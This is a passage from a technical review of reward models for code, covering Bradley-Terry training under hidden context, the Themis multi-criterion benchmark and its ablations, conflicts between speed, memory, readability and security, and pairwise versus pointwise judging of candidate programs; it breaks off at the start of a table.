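*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves a general result about mixed labels. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the labeler's identity or the criterion behind the label. When labels depend on hidden context, Bradley-Terry training ranks the options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average probability of winning against the other options.

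The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a score function that can give each option any value independently of the rest. The loss must also have a minimum, which a small penalty on large scores guarantees. Without the penalty, the slope of the loss is zero only if, for every program a:

```
average over b of sigmoid(r(a) - r(b))
    = average over b of P(a preferred to b)
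```

The right-hand side is a's Borda count. The left-hand side rises with a's score, so a program with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. In the circle of three programs, each wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other, so all three have a Borda count of one half and their scores are equal.

The balanced program also does badly under this rule. It beats the clear program on speed and the quick program on readability, so its Borda count is one half for any mix of labels, while one of the other two always has at least that much. Raising its values from (0.4, 0.4) to (0.9, 0.9) would not change any of the counts, because it would still lose to the clear program on readability and to the quick program on speed. A weighted sum, though, would now select it for any w between 0.1 and 0.9. Labels that record only the winner on one criterion don't show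 how narrowly a program lost. Labelers who weighed both qualities in each comparison might well prefer the improved balanced program.

The Borda count can also disagree with the majority. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates this with five people choosing among three colors, and the same example works for programs. Suppose 60% of labels depend on speed, which ranks the programs X, Y, Z, and 40% on readability, which ranks them Y, Z, X. If the data contain only X and Y, X wins 60% of the time and scores about 0.4 higher. Now add Z, which ranks below Y on both qualities. X wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival. Y wins 40% against X and 100% against Z, for an average of 70%, and now scores about 0.3 higher than X. Adding Z has reversed the order of X and Y, even though the labels comparing those two are the same as before.

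Halpern and colleagues show that the theorem also holds if some options appear in the data more often than others, with those options counting for more in the average. This matters for sampled code because a policy may write the same solution many times with small variations. Several near-copies of Z would push Y further ahead. One proposed correction gives less weight to options that have close neighbors, but it requires a measure of how similar two options are, which is hard to define for programs. The fast program and the buggy one look much alike, so a measure based on their text might treat the fast program, which is correct, as a copy of the buggy one.

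### How far the theorem applies to real reward models

Real reward models don't meet the theorem's conditions. They learn from limited data, and one network produces all the scores, so changing one program's score changes others. Sharing weights lets the model score new programs, but it can cause a worse error than any in the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a linear layer on top of fixed features can rank two options in the wrong order even when every judge agrees on them. For code, this means a dominated program could outscore the program that dominates it. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites later work in which reweighting the Bradley-Terry loss prevents this. These proofs show that such cases exist, but not how common they are in trained models.

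Hidden context is sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned order matches the order of average quality if the hidden factor adds the same kind of independent random variation to every option. Random variation in measured running time could meet this condition, but a switch from judging speed to judging readability doesn't, because it raises the ratings of some programs and lowers those of others. AceCodeRM and CodeScaler avoid conflicts between criteria by taking their preference labels only from correctness tests.

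The same paper includes an experiment with chatbot data, in which some labels identify the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The authors trained reward models on each kind of label and on both together. They then gave the models one safe and one harmful response to each of 187 prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

| Training labels | Harmful response scored higher (%) | Accuracy on helpfulness (%) |
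|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7 | 49.5 |
| Both | 25.1 | 68.2 |

The combined model falls between the two specialists on both measures. It prefers the harmful response in a quarter of the pairs, a rate that nobody chose. With the original labels, models trained on the combined data could infer from the prompt which criterion applied and adjust to it. The team therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion, so that the prompt no longer revealed the criterion. This is encouraging for code, because a developer can remove that source of hidden context by naming the criterion in the reward model's input.

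The paper's remedy is to predict a range of possible scores for each response and choose the response with the highest low end. One version reduced the rate of harmful choices to 13.4%, with 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness. In a code model, a wide range could alert a developer that the criteria conflict for a program, but it wouldn't identify which ones.

### "Reward is enough" and its critics

In reinforcement learning more broadly, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Reward is enough* that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximization of reward. One of their examples is AlphaZero, a board-game program that received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It got no separate reward for good openings or for balancing attack and defense, but it learned both because they help to win. They also wrote that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations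 of objectives, and regarded methods with several explicit objectives as solutions to special cases.

Vamplew and colleagues reply that the single reward is the special case, since it is a list of rewards with one entry. Besides the problem with concave fronts, they argue that a scalar cannot represent some preferences, such as lexicographic orderings. They also argue that an agent that observes only a total has no basis for adapting when its goals change, while one that learns about each objective separately can adapt almost immediately. Finally, they think a powerful system that maximizes one number is more likely to cause harm.

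The objection about lexicographic orderings is weaker for code than it sounds. It holds when the first criterion is continuous, but a test suite has a limited number of possible results, so the number of tests passed plus a speed score can represent the ordering. The argument about changing goals is stronger. A team that moves a program from a server to a small device can quickly reweight separate scores for time and memory. A team with only the totals has to measure the programs again or train a new reward model.

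Silver and colleagues could answer that the team chose the wrong reward. If the reward were based on the full cost of owning a program for ten years, a policy would learn to write readable code because it is cheaper to repair, much as AlphaZero learned good openings. That may be true, but a reward model for code is given only a problem and a program, not the program's later costs. Silver and colleagues' hypothesis is about the abilities that develop once a suitable reward exists, so it doesn't help a developer decide how much readability to give up to save a second of running time.

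### How often do the qualities conflict in real code?

Combining several qualities into one number wouldn't matter much if the fastest program were nearly always the best for memory and readability too. *COMPASS* (Meaden, Jarosz and colleagues, 2025) measured correctness, efficiency and code quality separately on 50 problems from contests run by the testing company Codility. Three models each wrote 64 Python programs per problem. Correctness is the share of ordinary tests that a program passes, and efficiency is the share it passes of tests with large inputs and strict time limits. CodeScene, a static analysis tool, scores code quality based on complexity, duplication, naming and similar features.

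The table shows the correlations. A negative value means that one score tends to fall as the other rises.

| Programs from | Correctness and efficiency | Correctness and quality | Efficiency and quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three models | 0.655 | 0.089 | 0.022 |
| o4-mini-high | 0.809 | −0.014 | 0.005 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.655 | 0.067 | 0.224 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.503 | 0.359 | 0.165 |

The near-zero correlations in the last column are a problem for a single score, even though they aren't clearly negative, as they would be if fast code had to be ugly. If efficiency and quality are unrelated, then in pairs where the programs differ on both, the faster program is also the better-written one only about half the time. In the other pairs, labels based on speed would contradict labels based on quality.

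These correlations pool programs from all 50 problems, whereas a reward model has to rank programs for the same problem. A hard problem lowers both correctness and efficiency, which could produce much of the 0.655 correlation even if the two were unrelated within each problem. Quality also varies little, with averages between 89 and 93 for the three models, which makes its correlations harder to detect. The significance tests are unreliable too. The paper reports p < .001 for the correlation of 0.022 in a sample of 3,200, where the correct value is about 0.2.

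A principal components analysis, which finds the combinations of scores that vary most, adds no evidence of a trade-off between correctness and efficiency, although Meaden and colleagues also see a possible one there. The last component, with 11.4% of the variance, sets the two scores against each other. But any two positively correlated scores produce one component for what they share and another for the difference between them. Their correlation of 0.655 alone would predict that the difference accounts for about 11.5% of the variance.

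Prompting for one quality is a more direct test. When models in COMPASS were prompted for efficient code, average efficiency rose from 71.0 to 72.4, while correctness and quality each fell by about 0.1 or less. Only Claude Opus 4 showed something like a trade-off between efficiency and correctness. It scored 37.2 on efficiency and 70.9 on correctness with the efficiency prompt, and 33.6 and 73.2 with a prompt that stressed correctness.

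Sun and colleagues found larger effects in repairs to existing software. They took 17 issues from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports, that GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Reasoner and Claude Sonnet 4 had all fixed. Each model then rewrote its fix four times, prompted once each for maintainability, security, running time and memory. GPT-4o's rewritten fix still worked for 10 of the 17 issues with the running-time prompt, 9 with maintainability, 8 with memory and only 2 with security. Some of this loss would occur with any prompt, because the team chose issues where the first attempt had succeeded and a second attempt can fail by chance, but that doesn't easily explain why the security prompt did so much worse than the others.

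GPT-4o's results also appear to show a tradeoff between speed and memory, but the increase in memory use could come from the conditions in that batch of runs. In all 10 working fixes from the running-time prompt, the tests ran faster than before, but memory use was between 168 and 223 MB, compared with 21 to 111 MB for the original fixes. The memory prompt reduced running time about as much as the running-time prompt did, so the speed gain probably has a cause other than the extra memory. The increase in memory is also similar across unrelated fixes, and DeepSeek's fixes mostly don't show it.

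*Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering* (2026) measures a trade-off between readability and correctness by changing a model's internal state while it writes code. Correctness declined as the push toward readable code grew stronger. However, one setting for a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model improved readability significantly and reduced correctness by only 0.79%.

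Other evidence suggests that faults tend to occur together. *A Taxonomy of Inefficiencies in LLM-Generated Python Code* (2025) reports that performance problems often occur alongside problems of readability (0.48) and maintainability (0.46). For example, a program that repeats the same calculation in three places is both slower and harder to change than one that does it once.

These findings are compatible if many programs are some distance from the Pareto front. A careless program can improve on several criteria at once, and a single score only has to rise when it does. Conflicts between criteria matter more among programs that are already good, and a stronger policy will produce more such programs. None of these studies counts how often these conflicts occur among correct programs for the same problem. The COMPASS programs could be used for a first estimate by taking the programs for each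 problem that pass every ordinary test and counting the pairs in which one is more efficient and the other has the higher quality score.

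## How well do reward models judge efficiency, memory use, readability and security?

Reward models trained only on correctness judge running time poorly and memory use, readability and security moderately well. A model trained on all five criteria does much better, at least when one program in a pair is a clear improvement on the other. Most of the evidence comes from one project, Themis, whose team built both the benchmark and the reward models that score highest on it.

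### What the benchmark contains

Paul and colleagues released Themis-CodeRewardBench in May 2026. It has 8,866 pairs of programs in eight languages: C, C#, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Ruby. A label marks the better program in each pair, judged by a single criterion. Preference accuracy is the share of pairs in which a reward model gives the better program the higher score, so guessing would get 50%.

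Some pairs come from older datasets, such as contest programs with measured running times. The rest come from commits, which are recorded changes to a project's files. The file before the change is the worse program, and the file after it is the better one.

| Criterion | Pairs | Pairs from newly mined commits |
|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | 4,778 | 825 (17%) |
| Execution efficiency | 1,309 | 238 (18%) |
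| Memory efficiency | 289 | 252 (87%) |
| Readability and maintainability | 1,499 | 1,371 (91%) |
| Security | 991 | 769 (78%) |

The team mined the commits in five steps:

1. They searched public GitHub archives for commits that changed a single file in an openly licensed project.
2. They used search terms for each criterion, such as "memory leak" or "speed up", to collect examples, and trained small classifiers on these to find more commits of the same kind.
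3. They kept changes that developers had merged and not later reverted, from projects with at least 15 stars, five contributors and 10 reported issues.
4. Several large language models compared the old and new files and rated the change from 1 to 5. A high rating required a clear improvement on the criterion and few unrelated edits.
5. A language model wrote a programming task for each pair. Its instructions asked for a task that could lead a developer to either version with equal likelihood.

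A merged change is reasonable evidence that developers considered it an improvement. But nobody measured the running time or memory use of the commit pairs, so the labels for those two qualities depend on the developers' stated purpose and the language models' reading of the code. The fourth step also favors improvements that language models can detect from the text. Reward models are built from language models, so the commit pairs may be easier for them to judge than a random sample of real improvements.

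### Accuracy on each criterion

The table compares two reward models trained on correctness (AceCodeRM and CodeScaler) with two general-purpose models and two sizes of the project's own model, Themis-RM. Athene-RM-70B is a general-purpose reward model with 70 billion parameters.

| Reward model | Correctness | Execution efficiency | Memory | Readability | Security | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
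| AceCodeRM-7B | 82.5 | 55.5 | 60.6 | 59.4 | 57.6 | 71.1 |
| CodeScaler-8B | 87.4 | 61.3 | 72.3 | 73.4 | 73.3 | 79.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B | 87.3 | 64.6 | 71.6 | 75.1 | 75.0 | 80.0 |
| Athene-RM-70B | 87.7 | 67.1 | 77.2 | 75.5 | 78.3 | 81.2 |
| Themis-RM-8B | 91.8 | 83.7 | 92.0 | 86.1 | 93.3 | 89.8 |
| Themis-RM-32B | 94.3 | 85.0 | 95.2 | 87.6 | 94.6 | 91.8 |

More than half of the pairs test correctness, so the overall scores in the last column hide much of the weakness on other criteria. AceCodeRM-7B scores 71.1% overall but only 55.5% on execution efficiency, not far above guessing.

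CodeScaler is Skywork with further training on correctness. It scores almost the same as Skywork on correctness, but about 3 points lower on execution efficiency and 1 to 2 points lower on readability and security.

Paul and colleagues say that existing reward models often score at random on criteria other than correctness. This is roughly true of some models on running time. On Pie4Perf, a set of C++ contest programs with measured times, AceCodeRM-7B gets 52.2% and CodeScaler-8B 53.5%, compared with 82.2% for Themis-RM-8B. But the claim is too strong for readability and security, where CodeScaler gets 73%. General knowledge of code seems to help somewhat in recognizing tidier or safer programs, and less in recognizing faster ones.

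### Why some models score below 50%

Several generative reward models do worse than random guessing. R3-Qwen3-8B, which grades each program against a rubric (a written list of criteria), gets 43.2% overall. LMUnit, a 72-billion-parameter model that also uses rubrics, gets 27.9% overall and about 12% on readability.

Ties are the likely cause. Suppose a judge gives whole marks from 1 to 5. It gives both programs the same mark in 60% of pairs and ranks 80% of the remaining pairs correctly. Its accuracy is 32% if ties count as failures and 62% if each tie counts as half a success.

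Paul and colleagues don't state how they count ties, but they blame the low resolution of scores written as text, which suggests that they count a tie as a failure. Other evaluators give partial credit for ties. In AIMS's *RewardBench*, a Stanford lab's release of results from the general-purpose benchmark, a judge's tie scores 0.5, and ties make up less than 1% of the results.

If LMUnit does at least as well as guessing on the readability pairs where it gives different scores, it must tie on at least three quarters of all the readability pairs. Otherwise it scores the worse program higher more often than the better one. It would rank programs poorly in either case, but the remedies differ. If a model ties too often, its probabilities may still contain useful information. A developer could recover some of it by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probabilities the model assigns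 them, as the ordinal reward model described earlier does.

Generative scoring doesn't always fail this way. Nvidia's Qwen3-Nemotron-32B-GenRM-Principle gets 71.7% overall and about 67% on execution efficiency, level with the much larger Athene model.

### One network, several questions

Themis-RM is a scalar reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, in six sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Unlike CodeScaler, it can also receive an instruction that names and describes a criterion and tells the model to give higher scores to code that does better on it.

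The instruction comes before the problem and the program, so it can affect the hidden state from which the output layer computes the score. The same network can therefore score a program differently depending on the instruction. In the earlier exercise, the fast program stores more numbers than the slow one. An ideal model would score the fast program higher when the instruction specifies execution efficiency, perhaps 3.0 against 1.0, and lower when it specifies memory use, perhaps 0.5 against 1.5.

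The loss never compares scores given under different instructions, so these scores, like scores on different problems, may have different zero points and scales. The numbers therefore wouldn't mean that the fast program is better at speed than at memory use. A developer who wants to add the scores must first put them on a common scale. Getting all five scores also takes five passes through the network.

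In training, 65% of the examples named exactly one of the five criteria, 20% listed all five and 15% had no instruction. Paul and colleagues say the model can score code on any subset of the criteria, but no training example named two or three, and the method doesn't specify how the model should weigh criteria against each other.

The first of two training stages used about 110,000 mostly general preferences, including about 7,000 from people's votes between chatbots. The second used about 354,000 code pairs, of which roughly 127,000 came from commits. In another 55,000, a language model had inserted a bug into a working program. Pairs for time and memory from two large collections, Venus and CodeNet, were included only if the better program was at least five times as efficient, so they train the model mainly on large savings.

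### The two added terms in the loss

Themis-RM adds two terms to the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss:

```
loss = -ln sigmoid(r(better) - r(worse))
       - λ × ln p(better program)
       + μ × (r(better) + r(worse))^2
```

In the second term, p is the probability that the network, used as a language model, gives to the text of the better program. This term is the usual training loss for language models, and it discourages the network from losing its general knowledge of code while it learns to score.

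The third term is smallest when the two scores add up to zero. The scores 12.0 and 10.5 have a squared sum of 506.25. Shifting them to 0.75 and −0.75 reduces the squared sum to zero and keeps the gap between them the same. The term therefore discourages the arbitrary shifts that the Bradley-Terry loss permits.

The third term has the opposite sign in the paper, almost certainly by mistake. With that sign, training could lower the loss without limit by making both scores ever larger. Paul and colleagues call μ a "reward centering coefficient" in the paper's settings, and they call the term a magnitude penalty on the project's website. They also report that larger values of μ restricted the variation in scores too much, as a penalty would.

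However, the term doesn't directly limit the gap between the two scores in a pair, because scores of 50 and −50 also add up to zero. It limits the spread of scores indirectly, since one network must score programs that would win some comparisons and lose others.

Removing both terms lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 89.8% to 87.2%. Removing the first training stage as well lowered it to 85.1%. These results don't show how much each term contributes, because the two were removed together.

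### Naming the criterion helps only a little

Paul and colleagues tested the criterion instructions in two ways. They gave the finished model a list of all five criteria instead of the relevant one, and they trained another version with no criterion instructions.

| Version of Themis-RM-8B | Correctness | Execution efficiency | Memory | Readability | Security | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
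| One criterion named | 91.75 | 83.65 | 92.04 | 86.06 | 93.34 | 89.78 |
| All criteria listed | 90.94 | 81.13 | 92.04 | 82.52 | 91.42 | 88.16 |
| Trained without criterion instructions | 90.60 | 80.83 | 91.00 | 82.05 | 91.93 | 87.88 |

The first two rows come from the same trained network, so they give the cleaner comparison. Naming the criterion raised accuracy by 1.62 percentage points, or 144 more correct answers out of 8,866. Accuracy improved most on readability, by 3.5 points, and did not improve on memory use.

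The third row is the most informative for someone who wants a single score. A plain scalar model, trained on mixed data and never given a criterion, comes within 2 points of the model that receives one. This is consistent with the earlier argument that one score can't represent several conflicting preferences, because the benchmark contains few deliberate conflicts. The team selected commits that improve one quality and do little else, so the better program in such a pair is often at least as good in every respect. A model can therefore rank the pair correctly without identifying which quality improved.

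A different benchmark would separate the two models. Each pair would consist of a faster program and one that uses less memory, and the reward model would judge the pair once for speed and once for memory. A model with no criterion instruction would give the same ranking both times and be right only once per pair, for an accuracy of exactly 50%. A model that follows the instruction could reach 100%.

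Such pairs shouldn't be hard to find, because Themis drew both runtime and memory preferences from CodeNet. A simpler test would use the existing pairs with the wrong instruction. If accuracy on memory pairs stayed at 92% when the instruction named security, the instruction would have little effect on how the model ranks them. Paul and colleagues report neither test, so their claim that instructions separate the criteria has only modest support.

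### Training on one criterion at a time

The team also trained five specialist models, each on the pairs for one criterion, and tested each one on every criterion. The table gives accuracies to about the nearest percentage point, with the full model in the last row.

| Training pairs | Correctness | Execution efficiency | Memory | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 90 | 59 | 70 | 62 | 75 |
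| Execution efficiency only | 75 | 83 | 66 | 60 | 69 |
| Memory only | 70 | 68 | 84 | 56 | 69 |
| Readability only | 77 | 60 | 71 | 71 | 68 |
| Security only | 79 | 60 | 73 | 59 | 87 |
| All five | 92 | 84 | 92 | 86 | 93 |

A model doesn't learn to judge speed from correctness data. The correctness specialist gets 58.8% on execution efficiency, which is the lowest efficiency score in the table and 25 points below the full model.

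Paul and colleagues conclude that training on correctness transfers better to the other criteria than the reverse. The table only partly supports this. Among models not trained on the criterion being tested, the correctness specialist scores highest on readability and security but lowest on execution efficiency. Its high overall average, 78.6%, is due in large part to correctness making up more than half of the benchmark.

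No specialist matches the full model, even on the specialist's own criterion. The difference is largest for readability, where the specialist gets 71%, slightly less than CodeScaler gets without any readability labels. One explanation is that the criteria have something in common, so examples of secure or efficient code also help a model recognize readable code. But the full model also trains on many more pairs than any specialist, and a fair test would train both on the same number.

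The efficiency specialist has the lowest accuracy on memory. This would make sense if it learned to favor caches and look-up tables, which save time by storing more data. However, the memory specialist is the most accurate on speed among the models that don't specialize in it, so the pattern doesn't hold in reverse.

### Why the merged model failed

Merging combines the weights of separately trained networks into one network without further training. Paul and colleagues merged the five specialists, and the merged model scored 77.1%, almost 11 points below the model trained on mixed data without instructions.

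The specialists' own weaknesses explain only part of this loss. Keeping all five and sending each pair to the right one would give a combined accuracy of about 85.4%, so merging them lowered accuracy by another 8 points.

The team's explanation is that the specialists' scores have different scales. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't fix the size of the gaps between scores, so the speed specialist may separate typical programs by 12 points and the readability specialist by only 2. If the two prefer different programs by these amounts, averaging the gaps gives the faster program a lead of 5, and the readability judgment has almost no effect.

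Paul and colleagues tried to correct this with larger values of μ, but accuracy fell and the models became worse at ranking longer lists. This isn't surprising, because the third term mainly centers the scores rather than equalizing their scales. Scale may not be the only problem, since each specialist also changed its hidden states during training, and a feature that one network uses for speed may be lost when the networks' weights are averaged. A developer could check this by dividing each specialist's scores by their standard deviation, then averaging those scores instead of the weights. If that works well, the main problem was combining the networks' internal weights.

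### Does the skill carry over to other code?

Themis-RM has an advantage on this benchmark because it trained on similar material. Its training data includes training portions of three of the contest datasets that supply test pairs, and commits mined with the same procedure as the benchmark's commits. By the benchmark's counts, about 76% of its pairs come from these shared sources.

The test pairs were new to the model. Training commits date from before March 2019 and test commits from June 2019 or later, and the two sets come from different projects. The team also removed training examples whose problem text overlapped with a test problem. Memorization is therefore unlikely to explain the results, but familiarity with the type of pair may still help.

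The test is harder without the shared sources. On pairs for criteria other than correctness, Themis-RM-8B drops from 87.5% on the full set to 82.6% on the 599 pairs that remain, Athene-RM-70B from 73.6% to 72.5%, and CodeScaler-8B from 69.4% to 67.3%. Themis keeps most of its lead on unfamiliar sources. Part of the remaining lead may still come from similar training data, because many of the 599 pairs are vulnerable programs with model-written repairs, and Themis also trained on synthetic repairs from other collections.

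Readability is the exception. NoFunEval, an older benchmark, has 128 pairs from commits in which CodeQL, a static analysis tool, confirmed a maintainability fix. The three largest Themis models score 59% to 61% on these pairs, compared with 88% to 90% on the readability pairs from Themis's own commit pipeline. The smallest Themis model scores 65.6% on NoFunEval's pairs, and an older general-purpose model with 1.8 billion parameters scores 67.2%. With 128 pairs, an accuracy of 60% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the order of the models means little, but the larger models' drop of nearly 30 points is much too large to be chance.

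Maintainability may mean different things in the two sets. CodeQL can confirm that a change removed a small, specific defect, while the Themis pipeline selects changes that several language models rate as clear improvements. A team that defines maintainable code as code without analyzer warnings shouldn't rely on the higher figure.

The programming languages in the training data also matter. Paul and colleagues trained four versions of the 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 pairs each. The version trained on all languages scored 85.3%, and the one trained on Python alone scored 78.6%. The Python version did well on Python (86.0%), JavaScript (83.4%) and Ruby (about 84%), which check types while the program runs. It scored only 70% to 74% on C, C#, C++, Go and Java, which mostly check types before the program runs. The version trained on Java alone scored 81.4% overall, with more even results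 across languages.

All these figures come from the team that built the models and the benchmark, and no outside group seems to have reproduced them yet. A replication could start with the readability pairs, because 91% of them depend on a single method of finding and labeling commits.

### Separate outputs for separate criteria

A reward model could also have one output layer, or head, for each criterion. All the heads use the same hidden state, so a single pass gives a score for every criterion. ArmoRM, a general-purpose model with 8 billion parameters, works this way. Its small gating network uses the prompt to choose a weight for each score, and the final score is the weighted sum.

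For code, this design would keep the separate scores visible and let a developer change the weights without retraining the heads. But if a gating network sets the weights from the problem alone, they will be the same for a user with a small device and a user with a large server, unless the problem mentions the hardware.

ArmoRM, which has separate heads for different criteria, gets 71.8% on Themis-CodeRewardBench, including 62.0% on execution efficiency and 64.7% on readability. FsfairX, a plain scalar model also based on Llama 3, gets 73.5% overall. This is only weak evidence against separate heads, because neither model was trained specifically on the five code criteria. Paul and colleagues argue that their instructions make criterion-specific modules unnecessary, but their ablations don't include a version with five heads trained on the same data, so it is still unclear whether separate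 heads would help for code.

Some developers may only need a reward model that specializes in one criterion. *SecCodePRM* (2026) trains a process reward model, which scores code while it is still being written, to recognize secure code. The experiment ranked 20 candidate programs per problem and counted how often the top one, three or five included a correct program, and how often they included one that was both correct and secure. The security model did best on both measures, ahead of another reward model and of ranking by the policy's own probabilities. The second measure is closer to a developer's actual choice than judging which of two programs is safer, but it doesn't require the model to weigh a small security gain against a loss of speed.

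### What people prefer

The labels in Themis-CodeRewardBench reflect human judgment mainly through what developers wrote and merged. Surveys in which people compare two programs are rarer, and some leave out the pairs on which people disagree.

*Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (2024) includes one such set in its benchmark, CodePrefBench. Three annotators labeled each pair, and the final set contains 145 pairs without conflicting preferences. The benchmark also excludes ties. These exclusions make the labels more reliable, but they remove cases in which one person might prefer the shorter program and another the more explicit one. A reward model could therefore judge every remaining pair correctly and still be no help to a team that disagrees about style. With 145 pairs, an accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of about 7 points.

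*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) divides preferences by whether anyone can verify the best answer. It puts correctness, security and code smells (signs of poor structure) in the verifiable group, and efficiency, complexity and conciseness in the other. Timing two programs shows which is faster, but not whether a still faster program exists. That comparison is enough for a reward model that only ranks existing candidates. Conciseness is harder to judge because the shortest program is often not the most readable, and a measurement can't settle how to balance the two.

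*BigCodeArena* (2025) collects human preferences on code that has been executed, so that people can judge what a program does as well as how it looks. This should help most with programs such as games and web pages, where a fault that is hard to spot in the code may be obvious on the screen. Running a program for a minute reveals much less about whether it will be easy to change next year or whether an attacker could exploit it. And if voters only pick a winner without giving a reason, their votes have the same problem of hidden context described in the previous section.

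## Does comparing two programs work better than scoring each alone?

Language models judge code more accurately when they compare two programs than when they write a separate score for each. The advantage of pairwise judges over trained scalar reward models is less certain. In the most direct test on code, pairwise judges beat scalar models by a wide margin only when they reasoned at length first, and the test didn't include the strongest scalar models.

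A pairwise judge is usually an ordinary language model prompted with the problem and two programs. It writes out its reasoning, then names the better program or scores both. Each verdict covers only the two programs compared, so a developer with many candidates has to combine several verdicts to choose one.

### From verdicts to a choice

A pointwise scorer needs 16 calls for 16 candidates. The number of comparisons depends on the method.

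| Method | Comparisons for 16 programs | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Round robin | 120 | Compare every pair and take the program with the most wins |
| Knockout | 15 | Drop the loser of each comparison until one program is left |
| Swiss rounds | 8 per round | In each round, pair programs with similar records; after the last round, take the best record |

A developer can also fit Bradley-Terry scores to the verdicts. This needs no extra comparisons, and it gives more credit for beating a strong program than a weak one. Reward model training uses the same formula, but here no network learns to score new programs, so the scores apply only to these 16.

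Suppose only one of the 16 programs is correct, and the judge prefers it to any wrong program 80% of the time, with independent mistakes. The correct program wins a knockout 41% of the time, because it must win four comparisons in a row. In a round robin it wins 12 of its 15 comparisons on average, and it finishes first about 77% of the time if the judge picks at random between two wrong programs. Assuming the bell curves used earlier, a pointwise scorer that also ranks 80% of such pairs correctly would put it first only about 32% of the time. This is because a single low score counts against the program in all 15 pairs.

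Real judges repeat their mistakes, though. A wrong program that looks convincing in one comparison will probably look convincing in the next, and when that happens, extra comparisons help much less than this calculation suggests.

### Models that judge their own programs

Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, had language models write up to 16 programs for a problem and then choose among their own programs. In the pointwise version, the model gives each program a mark from 1 to 10 for correctness. In the pairwise version, it sees two programs and marks both on the same scale, and the higher mark wins. Clear wins count for more than narrow ones:

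```
weight = max(|mark of a - mark of b| / 9, 0.1)
score  = sum of (weight × outcome) / sum of weights

outcome: 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie, 0 for a loss
```

A program that wins one comparison by 9 to 3 and loses another by 6 to 7 gets a score of 0.86, whereas a plain count of wins would give it 0.5. The method first compares every program with at least two others. It then runs Swiss rounds, which pair programs with similar scores, because those comparisons give the most information about the programs' order. The team allowed 16, 32 or 48 comparisons for 16 programs.

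The table shows how much more often the pairwise version chose a correct program. For SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 bug reports from real projects, the model chose among eight patches.

| Benchmark | Model | Gain over pointwise marks (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v5 | GPT-OSS-20B | 8.6 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4.3 |
| CodeContests | GPT-OSS-20B | 7.3 |
| CodeContests | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.7 |
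| SWE-bench Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0 |

The gain of "up to 10%" reported in the abstract comes from a mathematics contest. The gains on code are smaller but consistent, and on CodeContests they amount to 11 or 12 problems out of 165.

Some of the gain could come from extra computation, because 48 comparisons take more calls than 16 marks. Singh and colleagues also compared the methods with 64 calls each. The pointwise version used 32 calls to write programs and 32 to mark them, while the pairwise version used 16 to write programs and 48 to compare them. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the pairwise version averaged about 45% on the code benchmarks and the pointwise version about 33%. A closer control would mark each of the same 16 programs three times and average the marks, which would also break many ties.

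The choice of which programs to compare had a smaller effect. On LiveCodeBench v6, GPT-OSS-20B reached 76.3% with 48 comparisons chosen by the method and 72.5% with random pairs, a difference of five problems out of 131.

### Sixteen candidates, four correct

An example from Singh and colleagues shows how scoring each program alone can fail. The problem gives a list of group sizes and a list of elements. For each group, the program must find the first element that divides the group's size, or return −1 if none does. Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote 16 programs, and four were correct.

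When the model scored the programs one at a time, it gave 12 of them 10 out of 10, including nine wrong ones. One correct program got only 3. The tie at 10 went to the first program in the list, which tries every element for every group. With 100,000 of each, this could take 10 billion divisions, and the program exceeded the time limit.

The pairwise ranking put a correct program first, with a weighted score of 0.917. This program stores the position of each element in a look-up table and checks only the divisors of each group's size, which takes about 316 steps for a size of 100,000. A judge can easily tell this method from the slow one when it sees both. If it sees only the slow one, it may not think about speed, since that method also gives the right answer on small inputs. The ranking still wasn't fully reliable, since a wrong program came second.

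In this case, full marks did not help identify the correct programs. Three of the 12 programs that scored 10 out of 10 were correct (25%), the same share as among all 16.

Pairwise judging also makes mistakes. In another problem, only one of the 16 programs was correct. Pointwise scoring gave all 16 full marks and chose the correct one only because it was first in the list, while the pairwise ranking put it last. In a bug report from Django, a Python web framework, the pairwise judge preferred a patch that changed two files over a shorter one that worked. The team suggests that a more complex patch can look more thorough in a direct comparison.

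The paper's examples are weaker evidence than its benchmark averages. The paper labels one program as correct even though the program builds a new set for every pair of split positions in a list of up to 300,000 numbers. That would mean about 45 billion sets, so the program as printed couldn't pass within any normal time limit.

### How much of the gain comes from ties?

These experiments compare pairwise judging with whole-number scores that a language model writes. A Bradley-Terry output layer returns a decimal number, so it almost never produces a tie and can separate programs that would both get 10 out of 10 on a whole-number scale. Paul and colleagues blamed the coarseness of that scale for the low scores of several generative models on the Themis benchmark.

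Singh and colleagues give a second reason to distrust pointwise scores, which is that Bradley-Terry scores have no common scale. But as explained earlier, this doesn't affect a choice among candidates for the same problem.

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides enough data to estimate the effect of ties. Of its 5,352 pairs, 2,103 consist of two programs for a contest problem, one that passes every test and one that fails at least one. The same models judged these programs both in pairs and individually, giving each program a mark from 1 to 5 when judging it alone. In about half of the pairs, the two programs received equal marks. The fifth column of the table counts each tie as half a success, as if a coin toss had decided it.

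| Judge | Pointwise, right (%) | Pointwise, wrong (%) | Tie (%) | Pointwise, ties as half (%) | Pairwise (%) |
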